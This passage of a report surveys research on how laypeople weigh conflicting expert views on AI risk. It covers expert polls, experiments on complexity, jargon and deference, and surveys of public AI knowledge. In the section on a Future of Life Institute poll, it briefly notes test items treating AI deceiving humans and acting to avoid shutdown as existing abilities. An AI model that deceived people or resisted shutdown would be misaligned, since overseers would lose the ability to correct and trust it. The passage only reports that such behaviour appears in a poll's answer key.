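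Public statements can correct pluralistic ignorance. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) cites studies in which revealing what people privately believed changed behaviour quickly. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support work on tools for deliberately slowing AI development. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because it "helps establish common knowledge". The signatures show that many people share the concern, but they are weaker evidence that it is justified, since later signatories could see who had already signed. Detecting pluralistic ignorance directly would require a survey that asks researchers what they think of the risk and what they guess their colleagues think.

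### Choosing between two experts

A layperson can't simply defer to the experts when two of them contradict each other. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might help: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, what other experts think of their competence (including their formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

In June 2023, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun took opposite sides in the public Munk Debate in Toronto on whether AI research poses an existential threat. Bengio argued that it does, because nobody knows how to ensure that a system more capable than humans will do what people want. LeCun answered that engineers will make such systems safe as they did aircraft, by building them gradually and with safeguards, and that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate.

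Credentials do not separate them. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton.

Their arguments are hard to judge directly because many of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning a layperson can't tell whether they are true. He suggests watching the exchange for signs of expertise. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never answers, the first probably knows more, although a polished speaker can create the same impression. Bengio and LeCun both had answers. About two thirds of the audience sided with Bengio before the debate, and slightly fewer did afterwards. Some arguments in the wider dispute are easier to set aside because they clearly don't bear on whether a belief is true. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, includes one that attributes the fear of extinction to status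 anxiety among prominent men in science.

Longer discussion may not settle the matter either. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. They worked together to find events before 2030 that would change their minds, but neither group moved much towards the other, so finding the arguments inconclusive doesn't mean that a layperson has failed to understand them.

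Interests are easier to check, and they can matter a great deal. Goldman cites a review of cancer drug research in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. In 2023 LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta, which stood to lose from strict rules on releasing models. He has since left to start a company built on an alternative to language models, so he now gains if people think language models are a dead end. Bengio worked at a university and had less at stake financially, but in 2025 he founded a nonprofit for safer AI, whose donors give because they take the danger seriously. This test favoured Bengio in 2023 but is less decisive now.

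Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because anybody may later be able to check a claim that only experts can judge today. Most people can't calculate the date of an eclipse, for example, but they can see whether one happens that day. LeCun said in a 2022 podcast interview that no language model trained only on text, however powerful, would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Later chatbots easily answered questions about such situations. Bengio's main warnings concern systems that did not yet exist, so much less of his record can be checked.

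A layperson therefore has some reason to discount LeCun's confidence about what AI will be unable to do, which was part of his case for staying calm. But this gives them little reason to accept any particular probability of disaster. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* denies that this whole approach reliably leads people to better-justified judgements. That seems too harsh for predictions that can already be checked, but about right for predictions about extinction.

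### What AI experts agree on

Goldman's remaining test is how many other experts agree. For a long time, the usual answer came from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the survey's mean as 16.2%. It also reports a median of around 50% among people who attended a discussion of the subject at Harvard, so the estimate depends heavily on who chooses to answer.

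Newer surveys suggest that most experts expect AI to do at least as much good as harm. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024. Of these researchers, 87% thought the benefits matched or outweighed the risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. Pew Research Center's 2025 comparison of 1,013 American AI experts with the public found that 56% of the experts, but 17% of the public, expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. Despite the experts' greater optimism, more than half of each group feared that government regulation would be too weak. In a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, which O’Donovan and colleagues summarise, the largest group (41%) saw both high risks and high benefits.

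O'Donovan and colleagues also asked researchers what one thing worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, fewer than named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or jobs (7%). The team takes this as a corrective to the prominence of extinction in public debate. However, they counted worries about "alignment and control", "advanced AI", "safety" and "disempowerment" separately. Adding these brings the total to as much as 12%, slightly more than for malicious use, although some answers may have been counted under two headings. A researcher could also worry most about fraud, which is happening now, and still think that extinction is possible.

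Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The experts fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. People can be experts at building AI without knowing a central argument about its dangers, and their opinions on those dangers should then count for less.

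The most recent detailed forecasts come from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters were selected differently, so their agreement that such an event is more likely than not is better evidence than the experts' view alone, though both groups may be reading the same analyses.

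Far larger disasters seemed less likely to the experts, and their estimates depended on how fast AI advances. These are the median expert's chances of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years:

| AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before one on this scale happened.

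Experts are most divided about how capable AI will become. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 51% thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, was inevitable, and 24% disagreed. In a 2025 survey, experts estimated the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by 2040. A quarter of them said 81% and another quarter said 30%, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

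Opinion may be changing. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. This doesn't contradict the 87% from 2024, because people who expect great benefits may still want them to arrive more slowly. But surveys of AI researchers have their own selection problem. O'Donovan and colleagues received responses from only 7.6% of the researchers they invited, and those with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond.

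### Telling people that experts agree

In 2015, Sander van der Linden and colleagues proposed the gateway belief model to describe how people respond when they learn of the scientific consensus on climate change. In this model, people first raise their estimate of how many climate scientists agree. The higher estimate then makes them more likely to believe in human-caused climate change and to worry about it, and this belief and worry increase their support for action. In an experiment with about 1,100 Americans, people who read that 97% of climate scientists agreed raised their estimates by about 13 percentage points.

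The later steps are much weaker than the first. Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues (2024) tested a climate consensus message on 10,527 people in 27 countries. It improved their estimates of scientific agreement, with an effect size d of 0.47, but its effects on beliefs about climate change were only between 0.06 and 0.10. If beliefs on a 100-point scale have a typical spread of 25 points, these smaller effects amount to about two points. The message had no direct effect on support for public action.

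Dan Kahan, a critic of the model, reanalysed the 2015 data and argued that people who saw the message differed little from the control group in their climate beliefs. In the original analysis, people who raised their estimates also tended to express stronger beliefs, but that correlation can't establish that one change caused the other. Repeating a number one has just read is also easier than changing one's mind. The experiment in 27 countries did find effects on belief, which answers part of this criticism, but the effects were so small that Kahan's doubts about the practical value of such messages are still reasonable.

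No published experiment appears to test the gateway belief model on AI. Researchers designing one would first have to choose which consensus to report. In one survey, 87% of AI researchers thought the benefits at least matched the risks, while in another, 78% of AI experts thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. A company could truthfully advertise the first figure and a campaign group the second.

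Researchers could randomly assign people to read one figure or the other, then tell half of each group that the first came from a survey of 4,260 people and the second from a survey of 111. If readers shifted their views towards whichever figure they saw and ignored the survey's size, that would be good evidence that they accepted the figure without scrutiny.

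## Experiments on complexity, trust and avoidance

Psychologists have tested whether complexity makes people defer to others or avoid a subject. They randomly assigned people an easier or a harder text on the same subject, then asked whom they trusted, what they believed and whether they wanted to know more. Most of the texts were about energy, economics or medicine. One experiment included self-driving cars, but none dealt with chatbots or existential risk, so applying the results to AI takes some guesswork.

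### Leaving a hard problem to the government

Shepherd and Kay (2012), in *On the Perpetuation of Ignorance*, tested the claim most directly. They proposed that people who feel ignorant come to depend on the government, and then to trust it, because criticising somebody they depend on is uncomfortable. They would then avoid news that could damage this trust, which would keep them ignorant. The idea draws on system justification theory, which holds that people want to believe the institutions they live under are legitimate. Common sense might instead suggest that complexity lowers trust, since a technology that is hard to understand is presumably also hard to manage.

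In the first of five studies, 48 Canadian students read about two experimental fusion technologies, which the researchers chose because they were obscure. One group read plain descriptions and the other read descriptions full of technical terms. Readers of the technical version rated their understanding at 3.28 on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.24 for the plain version. They also trusted Canada's energy agencies more to manage the technologies, with a rating of 6.31 compared with 5.39 (d = 0.61).

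In their second study, Shepherd and Kay gave 46 students either a simple or a complex text about a biofuel. The students rated how well pictures represented the relationship between the government and the public. Those who had read the complex text found pictures of dependence more fitting (5.13 against 4.28), but the two groups hardly differed on pictures of affection or equality. Trust in the agencies was again higher among those who had read the complex text (d = 0.61).

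These students also read that scientists only advise on Canadian energy policy, while politicians make the final decisions. The complex text made them more content with this arrangement (4.17 against 3.37), although both groups were on the disapproving side of the midpoint. This result fits poorly with the hope that complexity will lead people to defer to experts, as Hardwig's rational layperson would probably give scientists more say over a harder subject.

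The fifth study covered the whole chain from complexity to avoidance. During the 2010 downturn, 58 members of the Canadian public read either a plain account of the economy from a blog or a passage from an economics book that described the economy as a complex, nonlinear dynamic system. They then ticked the things they could do to get through the recession, such as growing food or walking dogs, and answered questions about the government and the news.

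| Average score | Simple text | Complex text | Effect size d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Things they could do themselves (out of 18) | 7.23 | 5.07 | 0.74 |
| Dependence on the government (1 to 9) | 3.64 | 4.83 | 0.66 |
| Trust in the government on the economy (1 to 9) | 3.66 | 4.94 | 0.75 |
| Wish to avoid the subject (1 to 7) | 2.40 | 3.12 | 0.72 |

Every difference went the way Shepherd and Kay predicted, but among people who read the complex text, average trust was still just below the midpoint of 5. Their average wish to avoid hearing about the economy was well below the midpoint of 4, so most of them presumably still wanted to hear about it.

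### Who looks away

The two remaining studies examined information avoidance, and their results are less clear-cut. In one, 163 Americans rated how complex they found natural resource management. They then read that the United States had either 240 or 40 years of recoverable oil left, and said whether they would rather not know how bad things were.

When the oil shortage was described as 40 years away, people who found the subject more complex were clearly keener to avoid it (a standardised coefficient of 0.41, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). When it was described as 240 years away, the relationship was weak enough to be due to chance (0.12). The difference was only just statistically significant. Shepherd and Kay measured people's sense of complexity without changing it, so the cause could also run the other way. Somebody who dislikes thinking about oil may call the subject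 overwhelming as an excuse.

If the pattern held for AI, people who found the technology baffling would be more likely than others to avoid warnings about the next few years, but no more likely to avoid warnings about the next century. Campaigners who stress how soon a catastrophe might come could then put off the people who feel they understand AI least.

The other study did vary complexity. In early 2011, 197 Americans read either the simple or the complex account of the economy and said how directly the recession affected them. They then rated how much they wanted to read nine articles, based only on their titles. Three titles indicated good news, three indicated bad news and three were vague. The participants believed their ratings might determine which article they would have to read.

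After reading the simple text, the people the recession had hit hardest were the most interested in the bad news. After the complex text, this extra interest disappeared. The complex text made the hardest hit more likely to avoid both bad-news and vague titles, but it didn't change their interest in good news. Shepherd and Kay take this as a sign that people were protecting their faith in the government, because a separate group had rated the bad-news titles as the most likely to challenge that faith.

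People who felt little effect from the recession reacted in the opposite way. The complex text made them more interested in the bad news, and this result was about as strong statistically as the first. They may simply have become curious. A summary that mentions only the first group is therefore misleading. Most people have yet to feel much direct effect from the more extreme risks of AI, which would put them closer to the second group, while someone who has just lost a job to a chatbot would be closer to the first.

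### How much weight the studies can bear

With 24 people in each group, the first study measured the effect on trust very imprecisely. The standard error of d is roughly:

√(4/48 + 0.61² / (2 × 48)) ≈ 0.295

The 95% interval is then 0.61 ± 1.96 × 0.295, or about 0.03 to 1.19. The true effect could be too small to notice or larger than most effects in social psychology.

Three of the five studies compared trust after a simple and a complex text, with 152 participants in total. Pooling these comparisons gives a d of about 0.66, with an interval from 0.34 to 0.99, which rules out a trivial effect if these are the only studies of their kind. This condition matters because small studies often miss real effects. Even if the true effect were 0.66, three studies of these sizes would all reach statistical significance only about one time in four. Shepherd and Kay may have been lucky, or they may have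 run other studies that found no significant effect and went unpublished.

*When government confidence undermines public involvement in modern disasters* (2014) adds two studies, on the economic crisis and the 2010 BP oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. People were less inclined to learn about a disaster when they saw the government as competent and capable of acting. This supports the last link of the chain, from trust to avoidance, but it is not an independent check because the same two researchers did the work.

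The evidence that feeling dependent increases trust is also weaker than the evidence that the texts affected trust. Shepherd and Kay randomly assigned which text people read, but not how dependent they felt. They inferred that dependence increased trust because people who felt more dependent also trusted more, but a generally favourable view of government, for example, could explain both.

Trust could also have risen without any wish to defend the system. A student who can't follow a description of a fusion reactor has good reason to want someone else in charge of it. The researchers had told students that scientists worked in the agencies alongside politicians and policymakers, so some of the trust may have been trust in scientists. But students in the second study became more willing to let politicians overrule scientists, and sensible deference doesn't explain why the worst-affected Americans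 avoided bad news but not good news. The motivational account explains both results better, though each comes from one study.

The texts on the economy differed in more than difficulty. An account of the economy as a nonlinear dynamic system is hard to read, but it also suggests that nobody can easily predict or control the economy. Readers may have felt helpless because of what they learned, not because they failed to understand it. The same ambiguity would arise with AI. People have a reason to leave AI to someone else if they are told that they wouldn't understand how it works, but much less of one if they are told that nobody fully understands it.

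### Simple texts persuade better

*The seduction of easiness* (Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues, 2012) found that laypeople agreed more with medical claims when the arguments for them used everyday words than when they were full of technical terms. Readers of the easy version also had more confidence in their own judgement and felt less need to ask an expert. Psychologists call this the easiness effect. It is the opposite of what we would expect if complexity made people accept whatever they read.

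The same team later repeated the test with real journalism. *Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers* (Fradera, 2017) describes how 73 German adults imagined helping a friend with a health question, such as whether eating chillies lowers blood pressure. They read two articles from the popular press, including the tabloid Bild, and two digests for medical professionals. They found both kinds credible, but after reading the popular articles they agreed more with the claims and were less likely to want an expert's advice. The researchers suggest that simplified accounts give people "the impression of having already obtained a fairly complete picture" (quoted in Times Higher Education, *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy*).

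These findings contradict Shepherd and Kay less than they seem to. In both sets of experiments, people who read something difficult wanted someone more capable to handle the matter. The difference concerns the message itself, which Shepherd and Kay didn't ask about. Readers apparently doubt a difficult text but rely more on other people after reading it. This counts against the idea that complexity helps a default narrative spread. "AI is only a tool" and "AI will kill everyone" are both easy to understand. On this evidence, people would accept such slogans because they are simple, and a reader who found AI bewildering would be more inclined to look for expert advice.

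Prior beliefs limit the effect of easy wording. In *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts’ Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (2021), Scharrer's team gave easy and difficult texts about the causes of climate change to 43 German students who all firmly believed that humans cause it. Easy wording made the students more confident and the author seem more credible when the text attributed climate change to methane emissions or deforestation, but made no detectable difference when the text attributed it to the sun or the Earth's orbit. People who already have a view of AI may therefore be uncritical of simple articles that support it and resist those that don't. The sample was small, though, and included nobody who doubted human-caused climate change.

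Warnings reduce the persuasive effect of easy wording but do not remove it. *A new dimension of simplified science communication* (2025) reviews experiments in which readers learned that a topic was controversial or complex, or saw a label saying that fact-checkers disputed the article. The labels lowered agreement and made people more eager to consult experts, but misinformation was still more persuasive when its wording was easy. Easy wording also kept its advantage when the source was untrustworthy.

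The paper also reports a new experiment with 179 students, who watched animated summaries of psychology research. The students found simple summaries more credible than technical ones (5.16 against 4.56 on a seven-point scale) and were somewhat more confident that they could evaluate the research after watching them. Simple summaries didn't significantly increase their willingness to decide without further information, which stayed around 3 out of 7. Showing some of the students a four-and-a-half-minute film about the easiness effect beforehand made no difference.

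Larger studies have found less support for the effect. Fick, Rudolph and Hendriks (2025), in *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science*, tested texts with varying amounts of jargon on 1,192 people and did not reproduce the harmful effects of simplicity. Avoiding jargon made the author seem more honest and better-intentioned. Jonas, Kerwer and colleagues (2023), in *Indicators of trustworthiness in lay-friendly research summaries*, gave 1,467 readers summaries that varied in difficulty and scientific style. Difficulty had no effect on trustworthiness, while a more scientific style increased it.

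Their study mainly measured trustworthiness, so it did not settle whether easy texts make people feel less need of experts. But it does separate looking scientific from being hard to read, which many people confuse, and it was looking scientific that made texts seem more trustworthy. A glossy report on AI safety from a company or campaigner could therefore gain credibility from its references and methods section even if its readers found every sentence easy.

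### Jargon and resistance

Technical language can also make people push back. In *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication* (Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues, 2019), 650 American adults read short paragraphs about self-driving cars, surgical robots and the 3D printing of living tissue. Each paragraph contained either ten technical terms or plain equivalents. People who read the jargon rated the ease of reading at 4.57 out of 7, compared with 5.27 for those who read the plain versions. Some of the jargon readers could see a definition by moving the mouse over a term, but this didn't make reading feel any easier.

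Readers who found the messages more difficult also tended to resist them rather than accept them. The researchers measured resistance with statements that, for example, the messages lacked credibility or tried to pressure the reader. Readers who resisted more saw greater risks in the technologies and supported them less. Hillary Shulman, one of the researchers, told Ohio State News that people who struggle with jargon "start to counter-argue" (*The use of jargon kills people's interest in science, politics*).

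However, the estimated effect on perceived risk was tiny, a reduction of about 0.11 points. This is the product of three estimates: plain wording made reading 0.73 points easier, each point of ease went with 0.30 points less resistance, and each point of resistance went with 0.51 points more perceived risk.

0.73 × 0.30 × 0.51 ≈ 0.11

That is about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. The corresponding effect on support was 0.08. Only the first link comes from random assignment. The others are correlations, and an existing fear of self-driving cars may have made the paragraphs about them more irritating.

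A second paper, *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement*, found that jargon made people identify less with the scientific community, which was associated with less interest in science and a weaker sense of understanding it. Lab Manager's *Jargon Kills Interest in Science* reports that the two papers used the same participants, so they count as one body of evidence. Shepherd and Kay studied a stronger reaction than loss of interest, in which people would rather not know and so have a reason to stay away. A bored reader may come back when AI affects their work.

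Even so, jargon sometimes impresses people. *Scientific jargon can be 'satisfying' — but misleading* (Rogers and Shulman, 2025) discusses nine experiments by Francisco Cruz and Tania Lombrozo in which nearly 6,700 people read explanations of scientific phenomena in plain or technical language. Some explanations were complete and others were circular, meaning they assumed what they were supposed to explain. Jargon can make an explanation harder to understand but more satisfying, apparently because readers assume that the unfamiliar terms fill the gaps. This resembles Sperber's guru effect, but it concerns how good an explanation seems, and readers can admire an explanation of how a chatbot works without supporting the chatbot's use in schools.

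### When credentials count

Jury experiments are closer to the AI debate, because jurors have to decide between experts they can't follow. In 1996 the psychologists Joel Cooper, Elizabeth Bennett and Holly Sukel showed mock jurors a videotaped trial about whether industrial chemicals had caused the plaintiff's illness. They varied the complexity of an expert's testimony and the strength of the expert's credentials. Better credentials made the expert more persuasive when the testimony was complex, but mattered little when it was simpler and jurors went mainly by what the expert said.

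The two-route theory of persuasion predicts this result, which is probably the best experimental support for the claim that complexity makes people judge the speaker instead of the argument. The result doesn't imply that complexity favours any one account of AI, though, since distinguished experts disagree about existential risk.

Unlike jurors, who know that they are listening to something they don't understand, people with an opinion on trade or taxes often feel that they understand well enough. Meyers, Turpin and colleagues (2020), in *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert (economist) opinion*, asked Americans to rate the statement that trade with China makes most Americans better off. The participants then saw the answers of 100 people, all of whom agreed with the statement, and rated it again. The researchers described the 100 people as professional economists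 to some participants and as members of the public to others.

In the first study, with 204 people, participants' opinions shifted slightly towards those of the 100, but the shift was not significantly larger when the 100 were economists than when they were members of the public. Just over half the participants said they trusted economists on economic policy, but this trust did not predict how far their opinions moved. A pollster who finds that people trust AI scientists therefore can't assume those people will change their minds when AI scientists speak.

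The researchers suspected an illusion of explanatory depth. In the next study, 399 people first had to explain, step by step, how trade with China affects the American economy. After that, economists influenced them far more than the public did. Two further studies gave similar results. Even people who had tried to explain recycling or how a helicopter takes off favoured the economists, as though failing at one explanation had made them feel ignorant in general.

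None of these studies had a proper control group, so Meyers and colleagues added one in the fifth. Some people explained an economic issue, while the control group copied out a passage of text. The table shows the average shift towards the majority on a five-point scale. The first two rows cover trade with China, and the last two are averages across five economic issues.

| What people did first | Shift towards economists | Shift towards the public |
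|---|---|---|
| Nothing (first study) | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Explained trade with China (second study) | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Copied a text (fifth study) | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Explained an economic issue (fifth study) | 0.32 | 0.15 |

Explaining made no significant difference in the fifth study. The economists' advantage over the public was 0.17 points among people who explained something and 0.12 among those who copied. More people completed the copying task (403) than the explaining task (246), probably because many gave up on the explanation, so the two groups may have differed in patience or confidence.

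The researchers still found an effect when they pooled all five studies, but only by treating the first study, which they ran separately, as a control group. The effect was no longer significant when they used only the last two studies, which covered the wider range of issues. It remains plausible that people listen to experts more after discovering their own ignorance, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's title implies.

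The small size of the shifts may matter more for the claim about AI. Unanimous agreement among 100 members of the public moved people's views on trade with China by about a tenth of a point. Some people may have doubted that 100 ordinary people would all agree, but even unanimous agreement among economists moved views by no more than a third of a point. If people had simply adopted the prevailing opinion, their views would have moved much further.

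### What decides the reaction

Deference seems to depend on people noticing that they don't understand a subject and having someone in mind who does. For the students, that was Canada's energy agencies, and for the jurors, it was a well-qualified expert. In the economics studies, people apparently felt they already knew enough, so the subject's complexity did not by itself give economists more influence.

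People are more likely to disengage from a complex subject when it is also threatening and affects them directly, as the recession did for the Americans who avoided bad news about it. Tedious wording can make anyone disengage, though less strongly. When the threat is distant, or a text contradicts what people already believe, difficulty often has no measurable effect on what they avoid or accept.

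AI only partly meets these conditions. Many chatbot users may never feel ignorant enough to defer, and those who do may have nobody to defer to. The agencies in the energy experiments could claim to employ people who understood fusion, but AI developers admit that they can't fully explain their own systems. Polls also find widespread distrust of both governments and AI companies. Distrust alone might not prevent deference, because the Canadians in the recession study started with low trust in the government and still trusted it more after reading the complex text. But that government had managed recessions before, and no government has yet had to manage an AI far more capable than its officials.

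## What people know about AI, and what they think they know

Researchers can survey people about how well they understand AI and then test them, to see whether they notice the gaps in their understanding.

### Confidence and test scores

The National AI Opinion Monitor, a series of American surveys led by Rutgers University, measures both what people know about AI and what they think they know. Its researchers questioned 5,154 adults online between 5 July and 1 August 2026. According to Rutgers's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works, up from 50% in late 2024. Respondents also judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, and their average score was 48%.

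The 11-point gap between these figures means little, because 59% is a share of people and 48% is a share of answers. If the confident 59% had scored 60% and the rest about 31%, the average would also be 48%, and the confident group might reasonably claim to know the basics.

Among people who use AI every day, 82% said they understood the basics, yet their average score was 49%, one point above the average for everyone. This fits the illusion of explanatory depth. Katherine Ognyanova, who co-wrote the report, said that use "appears to increase confidence considerably faster than it increases knowledge". That may be right, but the survey compared different people at one time, and confident people may be more likely to take up AI.

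If people had to call each of the 12 statements accurate or inaccurate, someone guessing at random would get six right on average. A public score of 48% would then show no knowledge overall, because people's false beliefs would have cancelled out whatever they knew.

The result would look better if people could answer "not sure". The university's announcement leaves out whether they could and how the researchers scored such answers. Schumann, of the university's communications office, reported that people could answer "not sure" in the late 2024 survey. The score then was the number of correct answers, so "not sure" earned nothing, the same as a wrong answer. Under that rule, someone who knew six answers and answered "not sure" to the other six would score the same as a typical person who knew nothing and guessed all 12. Only the first person has noticed a gap in their knowledge and so has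 a reason to ask an expert.

The 2024 test was also easy to pass without knowing the answers. It had eight statements, five of them false, and the researchers classed anyone with at least five correct answers as highly knowledgeable. Someone who marked every statement false would have qualified. Someone who guessed true or false at random would have had a 36% chance of qualifying, but only 23% of the nearly 4,800 respondents did, presumably because many chose "not sure".

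### What people think a chatbot does

Almost everyone has now heard of AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 48% of the 5,119 adults surveyed in February 2026 said they had heard or read a lot about it, up from 26% in 2022. In the Rutgers survey, 72% had used at least one major AI tool, while in Pew's 51% said they didn't use chatbots. The questions differ, since a single try counts as having used a tool, but sampling may also explain part of the gap. Pew used a probability sample, chosen at random from the population, while the Rutgers team used a quota sample from an online survey company, which may include too many people who are at ease with technology.

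Pew also asked which technology first came to mind when people thought of AI. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%. Only 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, including films such as *The Terminator*, and 7% mentioned images and videos. People who think of chatbots first may also have them in mind when a pollster asks about the dangers of AI, even if the question is about far more capable systems.

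In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, worked with the polling firm Tavern Research to ask 2,301 adults what they think happens inside a chatbot. The institute's analysis focused on attitudes, but it released the full data. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) uses that data to calculate the results for four knowledge questions.

| Question | Correct answer | Chose it | Most common mistake |
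|---|---|---|---|
| What do chatbots do? | Write and answer questions with text | 86% | Play video games, or control robots (5% each) |
| How does AI learn to write? | It read huge amounts of text | 39% | Programmers wrote rules for writing (33%) |
| What is AI doing when it answers? | Guessing the next words from learned patterns | 28% | Looking up the exact answer in a database (45%) |
| What is a "hallucination"? | The AI makes something up | 51% | The AI creates images in its mind (21%) |

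On the third question, 28% answered correctly. Given the margin of error of 3.2 points, that is not clearly better than the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. But people weren't choosing at random, since nearly half picked the database. Another 21% thought the AI followed a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a person in the background wrote each answer. Regular users did no better than anyone else, with 27% choosing the correct answer and 44% the database. In an experiment on arguments about AI, a similar share, 24%, knew that language models predict text.

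Mishra worries that people who think of AI as a database will trust its answers too much. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist, raised a similar concern when Quinnipiac University (2025) found that 37% of adults used AI tools to research topics they were curious about. He said these tools generate text and aren't designed to judge whether it is correct. Mistaking a chatbot for a database is understandable, since many chatbots now search the web before they answer, but they still write the reply themselves and can get it wrong.

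Most people seem to know that AI can be wrong, however they think it works. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 adults from October 2025. In it, 74% agreed that an AI's answer might be wrong even when it is definitive, and 53% said they had seen AI give a wrong answer that sounded real. Also, 68% disagreed that an AI connected to the internet will never make things up, which a tendency to agree with survey statements wouldn't explain. People were less sure about prompts, with 18% believing that AI will always tell the truth if the prompt is well written and 31% neither agreeing nor disagreeing.

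Only 47% of the same respondents had heard people say that AI can "hallucinate", so many of them knew the problem without knowing the word. Questions about vocabulary therefore make the public look more ignorant than it is. YouGov found that 34% of Americans could say that "LLM" stands for "large language model", and 48% weren't sure. The journalist Taylor Lorenz commented that people don't need to know what the letters stand for to use an LLM.

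In the Wisconsin survey, 42% of respondents agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", 33% disagreed and 25% took neither side. The statement is close to the default narrative that AI is only a tool. Its wording may explain part of the split, because it is roughly true if it means that a chatbot waits for a prompt, but false if it means that developers choose everything the chatbot does. Even so, if people generally accepted the narrative, more than 42% should have agreed.

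### Does knowing less go with trusting more?

If ignorance led people to accept reassuring accounts of AI, those who know least should be the most trusting. A survey for the Future of Life Institute appears to show that they are. The institute is a campaign group that organised a 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause on training the most powerful AI systems, and a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, so it has an interest in showing that informed people are worried.

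Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes the consulting firm's survey of 2,000 American adults, carried out in the week ending 5 October 2025. Respondents said whether AI already had each of 16 abilities, would gain it within some number of years, or never would. About 24% got at least 12 right, and 15% (about 300 people) got seven or fewer right.

When the firm asked who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI, low scorers put the companies developing it first. High scorers put international scientific organisations first and independent ones second, both for AI at the level of human experts and for superhuman AI. For guidance on safety, low scorers trusted company executives and engineers as much as researchers at universities or nonprofits. They were also less impressed by the risks:

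| Opinion | High scorers | Moderate scorers | Low scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curing diseases is a good reason to develop expert-level AI | 91% | 83% | 68% |
| Mass unemployment is a good reason not to develop it | 67% | 61% | 53% |
| Possible human extinction is a good reason not to develop superhuman AI | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| Expert-level AI should wait for proof of safety, or never be developed | 71% | 58% | 45% |

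Low scorers gave less weight to the main benefit (first row) as well as to the risks, so they may be less engaged with the whole subject rather than reassured about it.

The test also makes a connection between knowledge and worry more likely. Two of its 16 items counted people as correct if they said that AI can already deceive humans and that it can already take actions to avoid being shut down. Both claims are part of the case for thinking AI dangerous, and people often learn them from the researchers and campaigners who make that case. These two items probably can't explain a 31-point difference over extinction, but they mean that the score partly measures whether people have heard the warnings.

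Self-rated knowledge showed the opposite pattern. Support for unrestricted development was 39% among low scorers, 39% among daily users and 46% among people who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert. A pollster who relied on these self-ratings would have concluded that knowledge makes people less cautious. Support was 52% among people who work in AI, who presumably know a good deal but whose jobs also depend on the industry.

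Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found that most people expect those who know more about AI to want to use it more. In one of their polls, 64% of 301 respondents predicted this, and all 36 executives they asked at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at knowledgeable customers.

The seven studies mostly found that people who knew less about AI were more willing to use it. In one, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test and then said how much they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, from not at all to handing in its text unchanged. Those with lower scores would use it more. In another, 1,006 Americans said whether they would rather have a human or an AI do five tasks, such as inventing a recipe or a funny story. On average, people who got ten fewer answers right on the test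 leaned about one point further towards AI on a seven-point scale.

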